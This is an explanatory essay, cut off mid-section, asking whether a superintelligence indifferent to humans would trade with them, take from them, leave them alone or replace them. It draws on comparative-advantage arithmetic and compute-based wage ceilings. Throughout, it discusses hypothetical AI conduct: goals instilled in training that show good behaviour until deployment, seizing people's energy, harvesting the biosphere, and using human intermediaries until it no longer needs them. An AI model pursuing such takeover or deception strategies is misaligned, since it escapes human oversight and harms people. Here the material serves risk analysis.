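# Would a superintelligence have reason to trade with humans, or only find them in the way?

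## The question and the choices a superintelligence would face

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether one would have a selfish reason to trade with people. Some argue that even an AI indifferent to human welfare would benefit from trading with people, much as a rich country benefits from buying goods from a poor one. Others reply that people would be slow, expensive and dangerous to deal with, and that a superintelligence would have better uses for the land and energy they live on.

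No superintelligence exists yet. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein note that companies own today's AI systems and make essentially all the decisions about what happens to them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (late 2026), Aydin Mohseni advises tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, and lists steps to take "while humans still have leverage".

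### Misalignment and instrumental value

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what people want. Misalignment comes in degrees, and Salib and Goldstein compare a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent with one whose goals overlap by eighty percent. Most of the debate about trade concerns severe misalignment. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, and he describes two ways developers could build one by accident. They might specify the wrong goal, or they might specify the right one but instil a different goal in training, which produces good behaviour until the AI is deployed.

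An AI that gives people zero weight is indifferent to them. It neither wishes them harm nor helps them for their own sake. Saying that it "wants" something need not imply that it has an inner life, since Mohseni treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does.

Such an AI could still value people in the way a manufacturer values raw materials. In Thompson's running example, an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible needs zinc, which humans own. Paperclips have final value for this AI, meaning that it wants them for their own sake. Zinc has only instrumental value, as a means to another goal, and the AI would readily replace it with a cheaper metal. Instrumental goals are also easier to predict than final ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares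 them to fuel stops: drivers head for many different places, but almost all of them need to refuel. Similarly, an AI with nearly any open-ended goal would benefit from energy, materials and its own survival. This makes it possible to reason about what humans would be worth to a superintelligence without knowing its final goal.

If an AI valued people for their own sake, it would have a reason to keep them whether or not they were useful to it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the example of horses, which lost their work to cars and are still around because some people enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having humans around more than it enjoyed whatever else it could make from the same materials would not kill them. Soares adds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. Someone more hopeful about getting an AI to care has less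 need of an argument from trade.

### Trade, take, leave alone or replace

An indifferent superintelligence has four broad options in its dealings with humans.

A superintelligence can trade, which means giving something in return for what it gets. Thompson's AI pays the market price for zinc in cash, effort or computing power. Salib and Goldstein imagine humans giving an AI some computing power to use for its own purposes in exchange for the cure for a deadly cancer.

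A superintelligence can take resources or output without paying, by force, fraud or compulsion. Taking leaves people in place, because someone has to keep producing, so it includes arrangements much more orderly than a raid. Thompson counts taxation that returns nothing to the taxpayer as a kind of theft. He analyses slavery in the same terms, because the owner holds a right to a person's output and pays no market wage for it.

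A superintelligence can leave people alone. Mohseni grants that if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching anything humans have, humans would lose nothing when dealings with it broke down. He also cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that doesn't need humans has less reason to harm them. Soares doubts that an AI would want to leave people alone for long. He argues that an indifferent AI would have reason to harvest the biosphere as long as it holds more energy than it takes to extract. People often say a superintelligence would not bother because the biosphere holds very little energy next to the sun, but Soares thinks this is the wrong comparison, since the AI could harvest both. An AI might stop short of harvesting the biosphere if a modest amount of energy would satisfy its goals, but not if its goals were open-ended.

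Finally, it can replace people, which means removing them and putting the resources they occupied to a use that serves it better. Soares points out that humans keep cows partly because nobody can yet take a cow's matter apart and reassemble it into something more useful. A superintelligence might be able to do this to people, for example by turning their matter into a better trading partner. It could also replace people without violence or theft, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials at market prices, which would leave them with less and less to live on.

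An AI could also switch from one option to another as its position changed. *Instrumental Convergence* describes a young superintelligence that hires human intermediaries for small, isolated tasks until it has its own factories and supply chains. That AI trades with people for a while, but it has strong reason to stop once its factories are running.

### What trading has to beat

Trade makes sense for the AI only if it beats the other options. Let V be the value, to the AI, of what humans supply. Against it stand D, the cost of dealing with people; U, the resources they use, including whatever the AI pays them; and K, the expected loss from the risk they pose. Write T, L and R for the AI's net payoff from taking, leaving alone and replacing. The AI trades if

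V − (D + U + K) > max(T, L, R).

The payoffs from trading with humans and from replacing them need to be measured against the same baseline. That baseline can be the AI using only what it already controls and having nothing to do with humans. The land and energy that people hold then count as part of the gain from replacing them. Their value could instead be subtracted from the payoff from trading, as long as it isn't counted in both places.

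For example, suppose human work adds 100 units to the AI's output. Trading nets 40 after deducting 15 for instructing people and correcting their mistakes, 30 for paying and supplying them, and 15 for the risk of sabotage. If taking would net 35 and replacing people would net 20, the AI trades. If the AI then designs a better robot that raises the net from replacing people to 50, it replaces them, even though their work is worth as much to it as before.

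In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky illustrates the same point, that a large gain from trade does not by itself settle what the buyer will do, with the example of trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. For the sale to work, you must have an Oreo to sell, and Arnault must want one, get more than $77 of use from it, and have no cheaper way of getting one.

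These sums all rest on opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by not putting a resource to its best other use. The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at the job. But if the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000. It makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, whose hour has no comparably valuable use.

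Opportunity cost is the best reason to think that a superintelligence would have work for people, and also the best reason to think that it would want them gone. It might leave work to people because its own time would be so valuable. But the energy and land that keep people alive have other uses, and the more a superintelligence can do with a unit of energy, the more it gives up by letting a person have it. Smith accepts that if energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve humans in order to run more AI. He thinks the main obstacles to making chips are things other than energy, and that most governments would step in before people starved.

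### Friction

Friction is the sum D + U + K, which is everything an AI would lose by involving humans, and it is subtracted from the value of what they supply. Critics of the trade argument base their case mostly on friction.

Dealing with people involves delay, error and supervision. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, claims that if a superintelligence is building a power plant or designing an experiment, "humans will just slow you down". The page gives the example of chess, where a human partner now makes a strong program play worse. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a plan that takes a week leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong than one that takes a century, and an AI would prefer plans in which other agents make few of the important decisions.

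These costs can rule out an otherwise worthwhile trade. AI Impacts, in *We don't trade with ants*, estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 a day, while light cleaning by humans costs about $35 an hour in the United States. That pay would be enough for the ants to live well. On this account, people don't hire ants because they can't tell them what needs doing or that there is a reward for doing it. Humans, unlike ants, can understand a request, negotiate a price and keep a promise. It is harder to say how much supervision they would need from a superintelligence, and the claim that they would only slow it down is conjecture, since nobody has built one.

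The other large consideration is risk. Humans might sabotage the AI or try to shut it down, but Soares sees a rival AI as the greater worry. A humanity that has just produced one superintelligence could produce another, which might be a real threat even if humans alone were not. If the AI left people alone, it would still face this risk and get nothing in return, whereas trade would bring it some output to offset the risk. But taking from humans or replacing them also has drawbacks, and a fair comparison has to include the resistance, the lost production and the effort of building substitutes.

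### Useful, alive and well off

Arguments about humans and superintelligence often don't distinguish between three claims: that humans would be useful to the AI, that the AI would keep them alive, and that they would be well off.

Humans could be useful to a superintelligence and still not survive, because supporting them might take more resources than their work brings in, or something else might be more useful in their place. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* also notes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular threshold. A superintelligence might have work for only a few thousand specialists.

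Survival doesn't guarantee a good life either. A commenter on *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a request for examples of such arguments, notes that an AI's needing humans is not the same as a good outcome. In some of Thompson's cases, for example, the AI keeps people alive and productive so that it can keep taking part of what they make. Mohseni adds that even a peaceful bargain that both sides accept can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. What each side gets depends on what would happen to it if the talks failed, and the stronger side can make that very bad for the weaker one.

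Humans could also be well off without being of much use to a superintelligence. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson pictures a future in which people have few skills to offer but live comfortably on income from what they own, because the machines respect property rights.

### Who argues what

Some writers see hope in trade or law. Smith thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people would still have well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because comparative advantage depends on opportunity costs and not on who is better at the job. When he reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that "possible" had never meant "guaranteed", and he called for limits on the land and energy that data centres use. Thompson argues that ordinary incentives would often stop a superintelligence from taking everything, but he expects a single dominant AI to tax the people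 trapped under it at best, and never to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that repeated small bargains become worth more to both sides than conflict. Their argument is mainly about AI at or somewhat above human level. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Hanson relies on a shared law that protects people's property even after their labour has lost its value.

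Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy objected in 2015 that the argument from trade assumes an AI would be unable or unwilling to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection more bluntly, and they expect a superintelligence to be both able and willing. In Mohseni's bargaining model of this worry, an AI that does not care about people leaves them as well off as they were before AI only while it needs what they supply or they can seriously hinder or harm it.

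The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Smith and Yudkowsky both accept the textbook case for trade between unequal partners, and both mention the horses that were sent to the glue factory after the car arrived. They disagree about whether energy and land would become what limits the amount of AI, and whether any government could still protect humans' share of them if that happened.

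## Comparative advantage and its limits

Arguments that a superintelligence would trade with people usually start from the theory of comparative advantage. David Ricardo set out the theory in "On Foreign Trade", a chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), partly to explain why a country might import something it could make with less labour at home.

In Ricardo's example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 men to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine, so it is better at both. But if England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets the wine with the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets the cloth with the labour of 80 men instead of 90.

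### Where the gain comes from

Yudkowsky's 2024 post about sunlight illustrates comparative advantage with two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia is faster at making both.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

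Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. With trade, Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia now makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9 hours, while Sylvania makes only hot dogs, 45 of them in 45 hours. Both countries end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

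Neither country works faster than before, so the saving has to come from the trade. Freedonia spends 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and avoids 9 hours of making 15 hot dogs. Sylvania spends 15 hours making extra hot dogs and avoids 20 hours of baking. Both save time because their opportunity costs differ. Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns in the 36 minutes it takes to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5 in the hour it takes. When they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than if it made the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have baked in the same time.

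The same reasoning works in general. Suppose one side needs A hours to make a hot dog and B hours to make a bun, and the other side needs a and b. Both sides gain at any price of p buns per hot dog for which

a/b < p < A/B.

Only the ratios matter here. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both hot dogs and buns, A/B would stay at 2.25 and there would still be a price that suited both countries. The gain disappears only if the two ratios are exactly equal, for example if an AI were precisely a million times faster than people at every task, which would be quite a coincidence. The theorem looks promising for humans because even being enormously worse at everything doesn't rule out a trade that benefits both sides.

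### Armstrong's cat videos

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong applies the theorem to a person and a powerful AI. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

Suppose the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers. She spends 10,000 joules on the video and gets two hamburgers that would have taken her 20,000 to make. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 to make. Both gain, as Freedonia and Sylvania did.

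But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy she spent on one. The trade saves it 10 joules, while taking her energy would bring it 10,000, a thousand times as much. She won't accept less than one hamburger for her video, since she could make that herself, so even with hard bargaining the AI can save at most 15 joules on a trade. As the AI becomes more efficient, it can make more with her energy and saves fewer joules by buying from her.

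Armstrong also asks what chance of success would lead the AI to try seizing the person's energy. He imagines that she can make a hundred videos a day and that the universe lasts only one day. Her energy would then be worth 50,000 videos to the AI, and he concludes that the AI would try to seize it even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. This leaves out the trade that the AI would lose by trying. A day of trading saves it 1,000 joules and a successful seizure brings it 1,000,000, so if an attempt ends trade, the AI needs about a one in a thousand chance of success, which still gives her little protection. It would need better odds if she could also damage it.

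Armstrong concludes that the guarantees have to come first. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people who already have some way of protecting what they own, but it adds nothing to the safety of people who don't.

Rich countries regularly trade with poor ones and mostly don't invade them, but Armstrong argues that their position differs from a superintelligence's. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, and never by as large a margin as a superintelligence would be better than humans. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would need time and effort to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. A war would also damage the invader, whose leaders would have to persuade their own public to support it. A superintelligence might still worry about damage, but it would have no public to persuade, and it would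 mainly want the energy and materials, which don't need winning over.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Ricardo compares what two countries have when they trade and when they don't. His comparison relies on several assumptions that are harmless enough for England and Portugal but look much less safe for people and a superintelligence.

The theorem assumes that both parties go on existing or, in Yudkowsky's words, that "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". The hot dog figures include the hours that Sylvania's workers put in, but not what it takes to keep them alive. A horse can still do useful work after the invention of the car, but its hay may cost more than the work is worth. People are better placed than horses as long as they own farms and power stations, because they can feed themselves whether or not the AI buys anything from them. So whether the assumption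 holds for people depends largely on whether they can keep their property.

The theorem assumes that each side can refuse to trade, and the weaker side's benefit depends on this. Freedonia has to offer Sylvania a good deal only because Sylvania can turn down any offer that leaves it worse off than making its own buns. A dictator who conquered both countries would still have Sylvania make hot dogs, because that saves labour, but he could keep all the savings.

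Yudkowsky gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. The colonists gained more from trading with them than from staying at home, and the fur trade lasted for generations, but the colonists also took the land. A party that profits from trade can later decide that it would profit more from something else.

Ricardo saw that his example depended on resources staying where they were. In *On Foreign Trade* he accepts that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's cloth-makers and their capital moved to Portugal and Portugal made both the cloth and the wine. Suppose each country wants one lot of cloth and one of wine. Together they need the labour of 390 men without trade, 360 with trade, and 340 if all the work takes place in Portugal at Portuguese productivity. Ricardo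 thought two things prevented such a move: owners feared for capital that was out of their sight, and most people did not want to leave their native country. He said he would be sorry to see these feelings weaken.

So even in Ricardo's example, trade is second best to moving everything to wherever it produces the most. Between people and a superintelligence, that would mean moving land, energy and materials to the AI, and the advantage over trade would be vastly larger than the difference between 360 and 340. This need not involve theft, since Ricardo's capitalists move their own money and keep the profits. People could likewise rent their land to an AI and live on the income, if it respected their title.

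### The cost of dealing and the choice of partner

Ricardo allows for the cost of transporting goods between countries, but the simple version of the theorem assumes that making a deal takes no time or resources. This assumption matters more as the gap in ability grows. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at everything, buying 15 hot dogs from Sylvania would save it 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. Freedonia could make as many buns in those 3.6 seconds as it used to make in an hour, so it would still gain the same number of buns from the trade. But if it took Freedonia four seconds to place the order and inspect the hot dogs, it would do better to make them itself. In Armstrong's example, the AI saves 10 joules, the energy a 10-watt lamp uses in one second, so the trade is worthwhile only if arranging it takes less energy than that.

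An AI could reduce these burdens. It can do other work while it waits for a person to finish, so slowness alone need not be much of a problem. It could also place one order for a million hot dogs and spread the effort of negotiating over all of them. Checking is harder to spread, because more work means more mistakes to find. A comment on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that people would be so slow and error-prone that giving them anything important would make more work for the AI than doing it itself. Nobody knows whether that is true of every job, but the savings are so small that it wouldn't take many mistakes to erase them.

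The theorem also takes the two trading partners as given. When one of them changes, the trade can end even if the other stays the same. Ricardo imagines England discovering a better way to make wine, after which Portugal can no longer sell its wine to England. Similarly, if Freedonia cut the time for ten hot dogs from six hours to four, it would give up 1.5 buns for each hot dog it made, exactly as Sylvania does, and there would be nothing to gain from trading. But if Freedonia cut the time further, to three hours, trade would start again in the other direction, with Sylvania selling buns. Ricardo expected a similar reversal, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth. So progress by itself tends to rearrange comparative advantage rather than abolish it.

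The theorem of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, so it does not cover cases where one party can make new trading partners. Freedonia cannot turn Sylvania's resources into new partners, but a superintelligence might be able to use the resources that support a person to run another copy of itself. It would then be choosing between trading with people and trading with the copy.

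AI can already be copied. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, treats this as one of the main differences between human and artificial workers. Rare skills earn a premium because the supply of human expertise is fixed, but firms can copy an AI's expertise for the cost of the computing power, which removes the premium. The paper's worked example has fourteen people and as many copies of the AI as firms are willing to pay for.

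The same paper also shows that a team of people can beat an AI that is better than any of them alone, because people have different weak spots while copies of one AI share the same ones. In the example, a coder who writes badly and a writer who codes badly each have a competence of 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both reaches 5. This doesn't help against a superintelligence, because a team's skill at each task is the average of its members' skills. An AI that beats the best person at every task therefore also beats every possible team.

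The comment on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* goes further and claims that copying reduces the AI's opportunity cost to zero, because an AI that can copy itself can do two jobs instead of choosing between them. This is only true if copies are free. As long as they need chips and electricity, running one more copy means giving up something else. People then have to compete with the price of a copy and with the AI's other uses for the resources people consume.

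### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that "we don't trade with ants". The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it if they did. Katja Grace disputes this in her AI Impacts post "We don't trade with ants" (2023). She argues that ants could do a great deal of valuable work for us, and that we can take almost none of it by force, since the most we can do is kill them and take their dirt and the crumbs they were eating.

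She lists many things that ants could do for us. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack in a water pipe, dig a tunnel for a new pipe so that nobody has to dig up the garden, or check inside walls for smoke and rot. They could also leave our houses. People have used ants against farm pests since about 400 AD.

Her figure of $5 a day for a colony starts with food. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, or around $3 worth of sugar. The rest is to tempt the ants away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a small animal in a few weeks, which comes to about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. She says these are rough guesses, but they don't have to be accurate for ants to compete with a human cleaner.

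Grace blames the lack of trade between humans and ants on communication, and ants may not have the memory to keep an agreement made five minutes earlier. People could talk to a superintelligence, and could trade with it without understanding most of its thinking. If we could tell ants that there would be a plate of honey in the garden once they had all left the house, both sides would gain, and this deal requires no advanced concepts.

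People's dealings with wild animals that can communicate a little give Grace some support, and suggest that an enormous difference in intelligence doesn't rule out trade. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (Leca, Gunst and colleagues, 2021) describes the macaques around Uluwatu Temple in Bali, which steal things from visitors and return them in exchange for food. In parts of Africa, honey hunters work with a wild bird called the greater honeyguide. According to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (2022), the hunter shouts, whistles or bangs on trees, and the bird answers with a chattering call and flies towards a bees' nest. The hunter subdues the bees and opens the nest, and the bird eats the wax left behind. The partnership may be hundreds of thousands of years old.

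But these are unusual cases. People have found it more convenient to own most animals that understand a reward. They bred wolves into dogs that want to please them. A sheepdog gets whatever food and shelter its owner decides to give it, and it can't take its skills to another farm. Beekeepers breed bees for good behaviour, move the hives where they like, and replace the honey they take with cheap syrup. These arrangements involve some communication and plenty of useful work, but very little bargaining. A superintelligence that could talk to people might also find it easier to train, confine and breed them than to pay them what they asked.

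The honeyguide remains free and is usually rewarded for its help. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) notes that people sometimes fail to reward the bird, and that it sometimes fails to lead them to a nest. Such partnerships can also end. Orcas used to help people catch whales, and *Guides and cheats* (2023) attributes the end of this cooperation partly to the accidental death of one of the most cooperative orcas, since only a few had ever taken part. Honeyguides seem to be born willing to guide people, so their partnership is less fragile. Humans are more like honeyguides than orcas in this way, because most people know how to trade. If trade between humans and a superintelligence ended, it would more likely be because the AI no longer wanted what humans were selling.

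Grace concedes that at some point people may be able to do nothing that an AI can't do better. They would then be less useful to the AI than talking ants would be to us, since ants can do plenty of things that we can't. She points out that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people could keep some niche jobs for a while. By Ricardo's argument, they could even keep jobs that the AI did better, but only if the AI gained more from their work than it spent on asking for it and checking it.

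Grace adds that even a creature with no skills can be worth trading with, because it can move out of the way and save someone the trouble of killing it. This is technically a mutually beneficial trade, since the ants would rather be in the garden than dead. It would be a bleak trade for humans, who might have to give up their land just to avoid being killed by an AI.

### What the theorem proves

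Two parties can both gain from trade if each has secure control over itself and its property, each can make something the other wants, their opportunity costs differ, and the gains from trade exceed the transaction costs. This follows from arithmetic, and it holds however large the gap in their abilities is.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine who gets most of the gain from trade. In Yudkowsky's example, any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both countries. At 1.6 buns, Freedonia saves about ten minutes on each hot dog and Sylvania saves four. At 2.2 buns, Freedonia saves less than a minute and Sylvania saves 28. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same point about AI and workers.

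The theorem also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose the person in Armstrong's example needs three hamburgers to survive the time it takes her to make one video. Without trade, she would have one hamburger and starve. Trading at two hamburgers per video doubles her income, but she still starves. The AI would pay up to four, so some prices would keep her alive. But if it learned to make a video for 10 joules, it would never pay more than two. Both could still gain from trading at a price between one and two hamburgers, but no price in that range would keep her alive.

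Some people who use the argument accept this. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that shows people would still have tasks to do in an economy where AI was much better at everything. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* reports that he acknowledged this is not enough to ensure that people flourish, and that other mechanisms would also be needed. The post itself argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, and has no bearing on what anyone is paid.

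*What Will Remain for People to Do* gives three reasons people would keep some work even if AI were more productive at every useful task: comparative advantage, customers sometimes preferring a human to do the job, and people wanting a human to make certain moral decisions. The last two depend on what humans want, so they would not give an AI a reason to trade if it was indifferent to humans and bought things only for its own purposes. Comparative advantage would still give such an AI a reason to trade with people rather than leave them alone. Whether it would also prefer trading to taking what they have depends on how well they can defend it.

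## What human labour would earn when AI workers can be copied

Comparative advantage leaves a range of wages at which a person and an AI would both gain. Copying caps that range, because an employer who can rent a computer to do a job won't pay a person more than the computer costs. What people earn therefore comes to depend on the price of computing power. Economists who have modelled this agree that there would be a cap but disagree about how high it would be.

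### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

Smith bases his hopeful case on the limited supply of computing power, or compute, which AI needs and human workers don't. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because there is only one of him and his time is worth more when he spends it on deals. AI can be copied, but each copy needs compute, and the world has only so much of it at any given moment. However good AI gets, its owners will have to choose what to use it for, and Smith expects the least valuable jobs to go to people.

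Some readers objected that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that abundance raises AI's opportunity cost, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the price of whatever AI does best. He suggests that if the economy produced $10 million per person, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

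Smith's argument works only if extra compute continues to have very valuable uses, as his example of the doctor shows. The AI was five times better at the job and could earn $2,000 an hour in engineering, so replacing an hour of the human doctor's work cost $400. If people build so many data centres that the best other use of an hour of computing is worth only $800, replacing an hour of her work costs $160, and she has to charge less than that to keep her patients. If the best other use is worth $50, she has to charge less than $10.

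Scarce compute protects people because they don't need compute themselves, but they do need energy. Smith therefore makes an exception for the case where making more compute takes only energy. AI's owners could then outbid people for energy, and he notes that similar things have happened in markets before. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

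One reason given for doubting that energy will be the main constraint is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little as factory costs have risen, so something else must be making the factories expensive. This is weak evidence, because Rock's Law is about the cost of a factory, while the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen enormously over the same period. The other obstacles are also largely engineering problems, which a superintelligence would be unusually good at solving.

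### A ceiling on wages

Suppose an AI needs 10^15 operations a second to do a certain job as well as a person, and hardware with this capacity rents for $2 an hour. Nobody can earn more than $2 an hour for that job, because the employer could rent the hardware instead. These numbers are illustrative, but the rent is not far from real prices. *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that in 2024 cloud companies charged $2 to $5 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip with roughly this capacity.

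Zhu gives a general formula for the ceiling on a wage W:

W ≤ λ × k × r

Here r is the hourly rent of the hardware, k is the hardware hours needed for one hour of AI work, and λ is the hours of AI work needed to replace one hour of the person's work. In the example both k and λ are 1. If the person were twice as productive as the AI, the ceiling would be $4. If instead a small specialised model could do the job with a twentieth of the hardware, the ceiling would be $0.10.

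If the rent on the hardware falls tenfold, the ceiling on human wages falls from $2 an hour to 20 cents. Suppose a person needs $3 a day to survive, which is close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. In an eight-hour day, she can earn at most $16 before the rent falls and $1.60 after. She needs at least 37.5 cents an hour to support herself, and twice that to support a child as well. An employer would still gain by hiring her at 15 cents an hour, but she couldn't live on it.

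The result depends heavily on how much computing the job takes. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, but later in the chapter uses a range that starts at 10^15.

| Hourly rent for 10^15 operations a second | Highest wage if the job takes 10^15 | Highest wage if the job takes 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $2,000 |
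| $0.20 | $0.20 | $200 |
| $0.002 | $0.002 | $2 |

At the top of the range, people could earn an excellent living at today's compute prices even if AI could do everything, and those prices would have to fall a thousandfold before the ceiling on wages reached $2. But a computer needn't imitate a whole brain to do a job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer can do a sum in a single operation, while a person may use the equivalent of billions.

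It is also unclear how fast the ceiling would fall. *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter by Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025), shows that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. A tenfold fall takes about three and a half years at the faster rate and nearly 28 at the slower one. The kinds of chips that AI runs on have kept improving for longer. Better algorithms also lower the ceiling by reducing the hardware a job needs. Between 2014 and 2023, they did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have done.

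The ceiling also explains why the energy exception is dangerous. Suppose chips cost almost nothing to make, so that the rent on hardware is just the price of its electricity. If the hardware that does a person's job draws 10 watts, an hour of her work is worth 10 watt-hours of electricity. Her body uses about 100 watts, day and night, and growing her food takes much more. Even a much richer economy wouldn't help her, because any rise in the price of energy would raise her wage and her food bill together.

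### Restrepo's model

Restrepo works out what would happen to wages across a whole economy. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of useful work, each with a finite amount of compute, and that total compute will grow without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy machines use as part of compute. He also assumes that doubling every input doubles output, and that competitive markets pay each worker and each machine what it adds to output.

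He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level without slowing growth. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because an economy that left any of it to a fixed number of people would stop growing. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only as long as they charge less than the compute needed to replace them would cost.

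This seems to conflict with Ricardo's theorem, which suggests that people and AI should each specialise in what they are relatively best at. Restrepo replies that when one country is much larger than the other, the larger country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. The AI economy would be the larger country, so its costs would set the price of human work.

If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

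Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Human work has become equivalent to a fixed amount of extra compute. Someone whose work would take h units to replace earns A × h, which is the wage ceiling again. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as compute grows. Once computers have 99 times the capacity of all human workers, people earn 1% of the total.

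In this version of the model, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates and then levels off at A, so Smith is right that AI's opportunity cost doesn't fall to zero. But it doesn't keep rising as compute becomes more abundant either. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, and new technology makes every unit of compute more productive. AI's opportunity cost and human wages then both rise, although labour's share of income still goes to zero.

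A falling share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. Autor and Kausik estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in real wages in the United States between 1954 and 2019. But an AI deciding whether to keep people has reason to care about the share, because in Restrepo's equation it equals the fraction of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working. He remarks that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped, whereas in his model nobody would miss us.

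In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the chapter, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that the chapter could be read as a formal version of the argument that a superintelligence would trade with people as we might trade with ants. Read this way, the chapter supports both sides. A person who saves an AI $2 of compute is worth hiring for $1, however large the economy becomes. But the AI could also stop trading with everyone and hardly notice the loss.

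How much a superintelligence would lose by doing without human labour depends on how early it did so. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate. If a brain performs 10^15, those computers equal only a million people, and a superintelligence with so little hardware would gain a great deal from the work of eight billion. He also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54. Even if a brain performs 10^18, human work would then be less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

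Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they stay in the AI economy, their work must be worth at least as much there. The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo accepts that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. Neil Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers much less certain. Workers today already live with partial automation, so a comparison with a world that has none doesn't show whether they would gain from further automation.

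### Korinek and Suh's model

Restrepo considers a long run in which computers can do everything. Korinek and Suh also study the path to that point, and find that wages can collapse before AI reaches it.

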